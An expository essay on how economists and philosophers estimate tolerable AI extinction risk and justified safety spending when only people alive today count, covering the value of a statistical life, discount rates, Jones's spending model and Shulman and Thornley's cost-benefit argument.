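# How much AI risk is tolerable if only people alive today count

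## What it means to judge AI risk by the preferences of people alive today

Advanced AI could make people far richer and healthier, and it could also kill everyone. A small group of economists and philosophers has tried to model both possibilities together to estimate how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting, or how much money would be worth spending to reduce it. The answer depends heavily on whose well-being the model includes. Future people might be so numerous that, if they count in full, their well-being would outweigh every other consideration. Many authors therefore use a present-generation base, which counts only people alive now.

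It isn't obvious how much AI risk is tolerable if only the preferences of people alive today count. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones took a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within two decades and concluded that people today could reasonably give up about 5% of GDP every year to reduce it. His earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), found that a one-time extinction risk above 25% could be worth taking if AI also halved the ordinary yearly death rate. These results seem hard to reconcile, and the value placed on life doesn't explain the difference, since both papers start from about $10 million per American life.

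### Where the numbers come from

Any such model needs values for how much a year of life is worth, how impatient people are, and how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists set these values by calibration, which means choosing numbers that make the model match something outside it. This can be behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, or an ethical judgment, such as the view that a person's well-being matters equally whenever that person lives.

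Climate economists have argued about this choice for decades. Their quarrel centres on the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future dollar of benefit shrinks when an analyst compares it with a dollar today. The philosopher Paul Kelleher sets out the two camps in a survey of the debate. As Kelleher (2017), in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, reports, the economist William Nordhaus used a rate of roughly 6% and Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review, an effective 1.4%. On those rates Nordhaus treated a given climate loss a century away as about one-hundredth as bad as Stern did. Under standard assumptions the rate breaks down like this:

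social discount rate = γg + ρ

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption, γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and ρ is pure impatience. Nordhaus started from the left side of the equation, with the returns that investors earn in markets, and worked back to values of γ and ρ that would produce them. Stern started from the right side, with the ethical view that a future generation deserves as much attention as the present one.

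We cannot infer both γ and ρ from a market return alone, because the return is one number and the equation has two unknowns. If consumption grows by 2% a year and investments return 6%, then γ = 2 with ρ = 2% fits, and γ = 1 with ρ = 4% fits just as well. The choice between these pairs may not matter for an ordinary investment, but it matters for AI, because a model in which consumption might explode and lives might double in length is very sensitive to γ and ρ separately.

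Baum (2009) points out in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates* that an analyst who wants to describe what "society" prefers must first decide who belongs to society, how to measure their views, and how to add those views up. The usual market-based approach counts only living humans, looks at what they do in particular markets, and adds up their views by "one dollar, one vote". Each step is a value judgment that data on interest rates cannot settle. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) conclude that an economist who excludes moral reasoning when setting the parameters should not present the output as a policy recommendation, though it can still inform one. Jones similarly describes his own cutoffs as neither predictive nor prescriptive in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute where he is a senior fellow.

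### Leaving out the unborn

Baum's point applies directly to AI. Jones's spending model contains a term for the welfare of future generations, which his baseline sets to zero. Jones calls that baseline "selfish" and says that putting a value on the term raises complicated philosophical issues. Setting it to zero raises the same issues, because zero is also a value, and nobody observed it in a market. Counting just one future population the size of today's nearly doubles his baseline spending.

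A single parameter can also hide the choice of whom to count. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner formally adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born. The birth rate matters only because it is subtracted from ρ, the rate of impatience, and Jones sets the difference at 1% a year. That 1% can be read as the impatience of people now alive, with nobody else counted, or as impatience of 2% minus a birth rate of 1%, with everyone born later included. The cutoffs are the same either way, so his results can fairly be read as results about the present generation, though the model also allows the other reading.

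In moral philosophy, a person-affecting view holds that an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, which in this literature means people who already exist. On this view, extinction would be terrible because some eight billion people would die, but the absence of their descendants would add nothing to the loss. Longtermism holds that effects on the long-run future, including whether future people exist at all, matter greatly for choices now. A longtermist would also count the loss of all the good lives that future people would have lived, which could be far larger than the loss to people alive today.

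One can count only people alive today without holding a person-affecting view. Shulman and Thornley do so on political grounds in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They point out that many people reject the longtermist premise, and that voters would not accept a government that acted on it, because it would impose extreme costs on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. They therefore look for a case for preventing catastrophes that would hold even if future generations did not matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does adopt a person-affecting perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but as one of several, and he leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future people, for later work.

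Even for people who sympathise with the person-affecting view, counting only those alive now is a little odd, because it excludes a child who will be born next year whatever anyone decides about AI. This hardly matters in a model that covers only a few years, but over several decades it leaves out a large share of the people who would live with the result.

### The price of a small risk

The central number in this literature is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the VSL is $10 million.

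The value of a statistical life (VSL) in the example adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, stresses that this is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency's rules typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% chance of extinction is ten times that, so applying the VSL to AI already means using it for a larger risk than usual.

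Some economists estimate the VSL from people's behavior, such as how much more employers must pay for riskier work or what buyers spend on smoke detectors and safer cars. Others use surveys that ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The agency's long-standing figure draws on 26 studies, 21 of wages and five of survey answers, and comes to $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Jones's round figure of $10 million is close to these figures, though now slightly low.

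Official practice has become less settled. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone. ABC News (2026) reported that it did so because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The Transportation Department has kept its figure, and its latest update took effect in March 2026.

Comparing a longer life with a richer one requires a value for a single year of life. Jones takes a 40-year-old with 40 years left and divides $10 million by 40, which gives $250,000 a year. That is about six times what the average American consumes in a year, which he puts at around $40,000. This assumes that all 40 years are equally valuable. If people cared 3% less about each successive year, the same $10 million would imply more than $400,000 for the first year and much less for the last.

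### Death, impatience and extra money

The models also use a mortality hazard, the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, written m0 without advanced AI and m1 after AI succeeds. If the hazard stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by it, so a hazard of 1% means 100 more years and 0.5% means 200. Real hazards rise with age, and the models simplify this in different ways. Jones sets m0 at 1%, although the 40 remaining years in his life-year calculation would correspond to 2.5%. Bostrom also starts from 40 years, and supposes that successful AI could keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

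Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which later well-being counts for less merely because it is later. It doesn't include the risk of dying first, which the mortality hazard already covers. At 3% a year, a good year four decades away counts for less than a third of a good year now. Pure time preference also limits the value of a very long life. A life that never ended would be worth no more than about 33 years at full weight if the rate were 3%, or about 100 if it were 1%.

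Finally, extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and γ measures how fast. Jones scores death as zero and sets the scale so that a year at today's American living standard scores six. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5 and a tenfold rise takes it to 6.9, but no amount of wealth can take it above seven. With γ = 1, there is no ceiling, and a 400-fold rise in consumption would make a year of life about twice as good as it is now. People therefore have little reason to gamble their lives on becoming rich if γ is 2, but they might if γ is 1.

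### What to ask of the living

If only living people count, we still have to decide what about them counts. Writers in this debate use at least three different answers and sometimes switch between them without noticing.

One version measures preferences by what people pay to reduce their risk of death. According to EPA's (2024) economic guidelines, the ideal value of a statistical life (VSL) would come from the population that a policy affects and the kind of risk it reduces. The agency concedes that it rarely has the time or money to produce such an estimate and must borrow existing ones. Analysts of AI risk have to borrow from much less similar risks, because nobody has ever bought a smaller chance of human extinction. This version is appealing because people back their preferences with their own money, but a poor person who strongly wants to live may still pay little. US agencies reduce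 that problem domestically by applying one figure to everybody, whatever their age or income. Jones's spending model rests on this version, as does Shulman and Thornley's argument for larger government budgets against catastrophe.

Another version judges risk by what would serve people's interests, whether or not they have paid or asked for it. Bostrom, for example, asks whether launching superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would raise the life expectancy of people now alive, or their expected quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs, years of life weighted by how good they are). If more years of good life are a benefit, his model records a gain even for someone who doesn't care about living to 1,000. The danger is that an analyst can conclude that people would be better off taking a gamble that most of them would refuse. Jones's cutoffs mix the two approaches. Jones bases the value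 of a year of life today on what people pay, then uses an assumed utility function to value 200-year lives, which nobody has yet been able to buy.

The last version judges risk by what people say they want in surveys or elections. They may want things that wages and life expectancy don't reveal, such as safety for their children or a world that carries on after them. EPA notes that people often say they would pay more to reduce a risk when doing so also protects others. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens, and they want governments to fund projects such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation once people are willing to pay for them. Under this version, future generations count for as much as people alive today choose.

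The spending, interests and stated preferences of a single person alive today can support different conclusions about AI risk. Suppose a 75-year-old woman with a small pension spends almost nothing on reducing her own risks. A measure based only on her spending would show little demand for safety. Launching AI soon might be in her interest, since without new medicine she has perhaps a dozen years left. But if asked, she might say that she would rather die of old age than put her grandchildren at risk.

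Counting only people alive today also has opponents. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Some critics reject the starting point because they hold that humanity's survival matters beyond the survival of its current members. Others could accept it and still dispute the model's assumptions, above all whether AI would lengthen the lives of people now living and how much those people would risk for the chance.

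## The case that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies more safety spending

US government agencies evaluate policies that make small cuts in the risk of death by estimating how many lives each policy would save, multiplying by the value of a statistical life (VSL), discounting benefits that arrive later, and comparing the result with the cost. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). They conclude that the US government should spend much more on preventing all three, even if future generations do not matter.

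The argument is strong because it rests on few assumptions. Anyone who wants the government to make roads safer at $7 million or more per expected life saved has already accepted the price it uses. The remaining task is to estimate how far a programme would cut the risk and what it would cost.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so their measure covers disasters with survivors as well as the extinction risk p. They take their main risk estimates for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least five-ninths. Each American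 therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their package would fund prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

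- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points off each American's risk of death
- 0.055% × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 expected American lives
- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion
- 80% of $646 billion ≈ $517 billion for Americans alive now

Most of these choices are cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate in the federal guidance. The calculation also puts all of the government's spending at the start and the whole benefit at the end. The last line excludes children born during the decade. People alive in 2025 account for about 80% of the American life-years that a catastrophe in 2035 would destroy, and the package still passes when only they are counted.

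These cost-benefit estimates also leave out some benefits. The same measures would make smaller disasters less likely and protect people in other countries. Death in a nuclear winter is also probably worse than death in a car crash, and British and American officials have recommended a higher value of a statistical life for cancer on similar grounds.

With figures that the authors consider more reasonable (a risk cut of 0.5 percentage points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from the larger risk cut, which is a judgment. It multiplies the benefit by five, while the higher VSL and lower discount rate together multiply it by about two and a half. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of the 1.85% risk within a decade, which is a lot to expect.

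Even the 0.1-point figure rests on a thought experiment. Given a huge set of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, the paper claims that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. The paper calls this a low bar, which may be right, but it doesn't divide the 0.1 points among the three dangers or cite a past programme that achieved anything comparable.

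The case is also weaker if we value years of life the way health services do. At $100,000 per QALY, the authors value the 0.1-point cut at about $412 billion, just above its $400 billion cost. Counting only the 80% of the benefit that goes to people now alive lowers it to about $330 billion, which is less than the cost. At $50,000 per QALY, an older rule of thumb in American medicine, the package as a whole fails the cost-benefit test, though the authors believe that many of its parts would still pass.

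### What the AI money would have to achieve

Very little of the $400 billion is for AI, although AI makes up more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion goes to biological threats, $10 billion to nuclear risk and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. Rounding the total up to $400 billion adds about $80 billion, eight times the maximum for AI.

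Shulman and Thornley don't test the AI part separately, but this is easy to do with their figures. The last column below gives the cut in the risk of a global catastrophe at which $10 billion for AI would break even.

| Assumptions | Value of the whole package's benefit | Benefit ÷ $400 billion | Break-even cut for AI's $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, $7 million VSL, 7% discounting | $646 billion | 1.6 | 1 in 65,000 |
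| The same, only Americans alive now | $517 billion | 1.3 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 0.1-point cut, current $14.2 million VSL, 7% discounting | $1.3 trillion | 3.3 | 1 in 131,000 |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million VSL, 3% discounting | $8 trillion | 20 | 1 in 161,000 |

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk per century is about 1% per decade. If we count only Americans now alive, the AI programme would have to remove roughly one five-hundredth of that risk to break even. If Ord's estimate is a hundred times too high, the programme would have to remove nearly a fifth of the risk, which is demanding but not absurd. For a disaster that kills everyone, the reduction in probability needed to break even is smaller, about 1 in 94,000.

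Most of the people such a programme would protect live outside the United States. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* puts the loss if everyone alive died at roughly 247 billion life-years. A 1-in-94,000 cut in p would then save about 2.6 million life-years in expectation, at less than $4,000 each before discounting.

So the case for spending $10 billion on AI safety looks considerably better than the case for the package as a whole. But $10 billion may not be the right amount, since it is a guess at what the work might cost. Under cost-benefit analysis, the government should keep spending until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. Jones estimates that point at 5% of GDP a year, more than a thousand times this AI budget.

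Ord made a related objection in an exchange with the authors. He agreed that concern for people now alive could justify substantial spending, but doubted that these numbers were enough to justify the whole package. He argued that a government should judge each part of a package by what that part adds. If the whole only just passes on the cautious figures, some parts probably fail, and a US government that tested each part would fund a notably smaller package. He also thought officials would be wary of a large budget based on educated guesses about risk.

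The case for the biological programmes is more open to challenge. On the cautious figures, to justify their $300 billion cost they would have to cut the risk by about 0.046 percentage points, or around 15% of what Ord's estimate implies for engineered pandemics in a decade. But the paper also gives a separate argument for them. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the programmes cost per year. This argument relies on how often bad pandemics have happened. Nobody can make a similar argument for AI, because there has been no AI catastrophe.

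Thornley replied to Ord that the main calculation was deliberately pessimistic, and that with more reasonable inputs each part would plausibly pass. The 0.5-point estimate was added to the chapter to make this clearer. He also pointed out that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That's fair, though nobody knows how to check whether this one is unbiased.

Ord also worried about smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and he put its official value of a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same package would bring Britain about one twenty-fifth of the benefit. Even the ratio of 20 would then fall below one. On the less cautious figures, the AI spending would still be worthwhile, because $10 billion would break even for Britain alone if it cut the risk by about 1 in 6,400. Thornley answered that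 countries could share the cost, citing the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which was worth it for the United States alone and more so once others joined. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

Testing each danger separately can also mislead. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two disasters, each of which would halve future consumption. Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert one while the other remained a threat, but only 60% to avert both, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful. If averting each disaster costs 35%, each project is worth doing on its own, but the best policy is to avert only one. This matters when projects are large compared with the economy. A package of $400 billion over ten years is well under 1% of US output, so testing it separately is probably safe. Separate tests would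 be much less safe if averting each of several dangers took 5% of GDP.

### How US agencies value lives and discount now

Federal practice has changed in both directions since the inputs were chosen. The US Department of Transportation's central estimate of the value of a statistical life has risen every year since 2012, from $9.1 million to the current $14.2 million, which is double the figure in the cautious calculation.

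The discount rates that US agencies use to analyse regulations were lowered in 2023 and later went back up. In Circular A-4, its guide to these analyses, the White House budget office had told agencies since 2003 to use both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration's 2023 revision lowered the default to 2%, dropped the 7% rate, and set still lower rates for the distant future, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision also recommended counting costs and benefits from a global point of view, which would have helped a policy that saves lives mostly abroad.

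*Executive Order 14192* (Trump, 2025) ordered the budget office to revoke that version and bring back the 2003 text. In April 2025 the office's director, Vought (2025), replaced the companion guide for federal programmes with its 1992 edition in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. A $400 billion spending package would fall more naturally under this second guide. The EPA has since changed its discount rates to match the older rules, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House's regulatory office also uses a 7% rate to calculate costs and savings under the order, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

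The 7% discount rate in the calculation is therefore official practice again. A 2% rate would have raised the cautious estimate of the benefit from $646 billion to about $1.04 trillion, but the package passes the cost-benefit test at either rate, and the rise in the value of a statistical life (VSL) more than makes up the difference.

The EPA's decision in January 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone is probably a bigger problem for the argument. A spokesperson told ABC News that the agency still considers and values those effects. But the Salata Institute's *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution* explains that you can tell almost nothing about health from emissions figures alone, and that the benefits can't be weighed against the costs without a dollar value. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's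 method for valuing health risks, told Planet Detroit that giving expected lives saved a value of zero was "unprecedented".

Scientists have far more data on deaths from air pollution than anyone has on AI catastrophe, so an agency that finds the pollution estimates too uncertain to put a dollar value on would not reach the step of multiplying by $7 million for AI. Shulman and Thornley could reply that refusing to estimate a benefit amounts to setting it at zero, which is a worse guess than theirs. I think that reply is logically right, but having to make it shows that the "standard" procedure is less settled than their argument requires.

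The value of a statistical life is still routinely used elsewhere. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that in February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance valuing children's lives at twice the adult rate and went back to one value for all ages. Shulman and Thornley's calculation also uses one value for everybody.

### Earlier attempts, and the trouble with counting everyone

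Shulman and Thornley cite a precedent for putting a price on catastrophe, the 2004 book *Catastrophe* by Richard Posner, a federal judge. At a talk that *Reason* covered, Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, with $700 trillion for the lives, at $7 million each, and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Yet *Mises Daily* quotes him as putting the cost of human extinction at only $600 trillion, which is less than $100,000 for each person then alive.

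In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) agreed that the dangers deserved more effort but complained that Posner had applied his framework thinly and unevenly. Posner gave superintelligent machines little space because he thought they were decades of scientific work away.

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) came closer to an argument that counts only people alive today. He estimated that the ordinary monetary values placed on a life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation (quoted in RealClearScience, *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?*, 2020). The US government was then spending about $4 million a year on finding asteroids.

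But Matheny also counted future lives, and Shulman and Thornley object to how he used them. They think an advocate should not count everyone who might ever live, calculate a tiny cost per life, and then tell a government that the project easily meets its usual threshold. A government that funded everything on those terms would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

They call this overshooting. A government that fully accepted the longtermist premise might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deny people technologies that would extend their lives. The authors expect voters to reject such a policy, and they also think it would be wrong to impose one.

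They also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis. Governments currently spend so little on these dangers that the best projects for saving lives soon are mostly also the best for preventing extinction. Later projects achieve less because earlier ones have already removed much of the danger. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading past 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending civilisation. The combined risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance reduces that risk by half a percentage point, and so does a detection network that halves the second. If the government already has the network, safer research reduces the risk by only a quarter of a point.

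This is a reasonable pattern to expect, and it probably holds for the first few tens of billions of dollars. It is much harder to say how much risk would remain after a government had funded everything that passes the test. The paper illustrates the overlap with a graph and describes each project's position on it as provisional.

### What people will pay for a future they won't see

Some projects do almost nothing for people now alive. The main example is a refuge. It would save too small a share of the population to pass an ordinary test of lives saved per dollar, but it could determine whether humanity recovers from a catastrophe.

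Shulman and Thornley justify spending on refuges by appealing to altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that citizens would give up to honour their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects, more than the package's AI budget of $1 billion a year. The $5 is only an illustration, but US agencies have counted this kind of preference before. When the Justice Department analysed rules on access to public buildings, it noted that the rules would be worth their cost even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each for others' access.

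A standard objection to counting altruism is that if I value your benefits, I should also value your costs, and the two may cancel out. The reply is that future people will benefit from the refuge without paying for it, so they have no costs to subtract.

Under their proposal, longtermists may campaign to raise that $5 but should not push governments to spend more than citizens end up willing to pay. The public is at least not fatalistic about the danger. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 92.4% of participants in one study thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk, and participants in another rated governments as the most able to do so.

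Ord disagreed with much of this political argument. He saw nothing undemocratic in appealing to leaders on behalf of future people, since we admire leaders who recognized a moral truth before their voters did, as some did with slavery. Thornley agreed such advocacy was fine, but said he objected to governments imposing heavy costs well beyond what the public would pay.

Ord also denied that longtermism has to lead to excessive spending. Someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. Similarly, people who care equally about foreigners don't usually conclude that their country should bankrupt itself on foreign aid. Ord's own long-term target was about 1% of world output, which would not be ruinous. He suspected that the paper compared its policy with one that nobody seriously proposes.

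Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't call for too much spending. He objected that they don't show where a government should stop, because they don't specify how much a project must reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs. Cost-benefit analysis does provide that threshold. On the paper's cautious figures, $1 billion is well spent if it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 650,000.

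## Jones's model of how much to spend on AI safety

Jones tries to find the best budget size, whereas Shulman and Thornley test whether a package of a given size is worth its cost. In his 2025 model, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much income people should give up beforehand to make it less likely to kill them.

### One person, one choice

A single representative person stands for the whole population. In the first period she divides her income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of that period AI kills everyone with probability p. If it doesn't, she lives out the rest of her life and never has to pay for safety again. She gives no weight to anyone born later. She chooses x to maximise

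u(c) + (1 − p(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility she gets from consuming now, V is the utility of the rest of her life if she survives, and β shrinks V because it comes later.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equally well in either use. A dollar of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. A dollar of safety lowers the risk by −p′(x), and lowering the risk is worth βV per unit. So

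u′(c) = −p′(x)βV

Now multiply both sides by x and divide both by u′(c)c. The left side becomes x/c, which equals s/(1 − s) if s is the share of income that goes to safety. On the right, −p′(x)x equals the risk p multiplied by η, the percentage fall in risk that comes from spending 1% more. This gives Jones's rule:

s/(1 − s) = η × p × βV/(u′(c)c)

The last term is the value of her remaining life relative to her current consumption. Jones divides $10 million by the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023 and gets about 180. He then assumes a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, which means 1% more safety spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so safety spending should be a little under 1.8% of GDP.

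In a draft from January 2025, Jones called spending at least 1.8% "likely optimal", but by March he had changed this to "could be optimal". In slides from July, he reached the same 1.8% from 0.1 × 0.1% × 180, using ten times the earlier effectiveness and a tenth of the earlier risk. These values are placeholders, chosen to seem low enough that few people would object.

### From spending to risk

For the full calculation Jones needs a formula for how the risk responds to money. He uses

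p(x) = (1 − φ)p0 + φp0e^(−αx)

The risk is p0 with no safety spending, and unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of it. The parameter α sets how quickly this removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones chooses α by asking what fraction of the removable part, ξ, would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

In Jones's baseline, the risk without any spending (p0) is 1%, and the danger arrives after ten years. Half of the risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Curvature in consumption (γ) is 2, and the person discounts the future by 1% a year. Jones also lowers the value of life, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. That makes her remaining life worth $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting.

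The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This is almost nine times the rough answer of 1.8%, mainly because η at that level of spending is 0.275 instead of 0.01. Jones also changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Safety spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
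| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Four-fifths is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
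| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective safety research can raise or lower the best budget. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, people get most of the benefit early and can stop sooner. If it removes only 20%, they also spend less, because the spending reduces risk so little.

In the last row, each future life counts twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because a future person would live it from birth. This triples the value of surviving.

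The 20-year row may deserve more attention than the baseline. In the working paper, Jones writes that many experts think catastrophic risks over the next decade are at least as large as those of Covid-19. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), extends the period to "the next decade or two".

### When the best amount is zero

The model doesn't always recommend spending. If the first dollar of safety does less good than the dollar of consumption it replaces, the person should spend nothing. With Jones's risk formula, this happens when

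αφp0 × βV/u′(y) < 1

The income y is set to one, and α is roughly ξ times the length of the period in years, T. The condition then becomes approximately

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP is the person's willingness to pay to eliminate all the removable risk. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Because the inputs multiply, making any one of them five times smaller reduces the left side to 0.6 and the best budget to zero. This would happen if only a tenth of the risk were removable, or if spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk. A starting risk of 0.1% would also reduce the best budget to zero.

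To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times and drew the inputs at random from these ranges, with every value in a range equally likely:

- starting risk: 0% to 2%
- share of the risk that is removable: 0% to 100%
- share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes: 0% to 99%
- value of a life: $5 million to $15 million
- years until the danger arrives: 5 to 20

The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones counted one future generation, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs at zero fell to 15.0%. With no future generations but the top of the risk range raised to 10%, the average was 20.7% and the share at zero was 12.8%.

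The 65.1% figure is the share of Jones's chosen ranges in which heavy spending comes out best, not the probability that heavy spending is justified. Someone who thought safety research was probably ineffective would choose other ranges and get a different percentage. Each run finds the best budget for someone who already knows all the inputs. A government has to pick one budget before it knows any of them, so 8.1% is not the right budget for it.

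### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The baseline result implies spending roughly $27 million per expected life saved, which looks odd because the model starts from a value of $10 million per life. A person who consumes $56,000 a year and gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000, and this lowers her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by a third of a percentage point.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The risk formula includes the benefit of ten years of safety spending, but the other side of the equation includes only one year of its cost. Jones's figure of 180 is the ratio of the value of a life, $10 million, to one year's consumption. Since the person gives up a share of ten years' consumption, the value of a life should instead be divided by a decade's consumption, which gives a ratio of only about 18.

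Correcting this is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten. The 8.3% that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5% then applies to a risk of 5%, and the 15.8% he reports for a risk of 1% applies to a risk of 10%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the best budget is zero, as Jones found for a risk of 0.1%. With his other inputs at their baseline values, the best budget is above zero only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. It would also be zero in most of the 10 million runs. Jones used the same equations and results in slides from August 2025, and he still gave the 8% average in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

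The rough rule also gives a smaller answer. With matched units, 1.8% becomes about 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, or more than $50 billion a year for the United States.

Jones's better-known figure, 5% of GDP a year, doesn't have this problem. It comes from spreading $100,000, the value of avoiding a 1% risk of death, over 20 years. But $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk, and in the baseline even infinite spending removes only half of it. The 5% is therefore better read as a ceiling than as a recommended budget. Jones does say that the right amount depends on how effective the spending is.

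This makes the size of the risk much more important. Jones describes his range of 0% to 2% as relatively conservative. He points to a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the researchers are right, the corrected model still supports spending 8% to 16% of GDP. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, warns that the survey answers might reflect overconfidence and the way the questions were framed. He quotes a former president of the main American AI society who complained that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

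### What the effectiveness figures rest on

Nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. In July 2025, Jones listed the evidence on this as an open question, and Lashkari put two question marks over the step that uses 0.01 for effectiveness. The baseline value of ξ, one half, is no better supported, since it is only the middle of the range from nothing to nearly everything.

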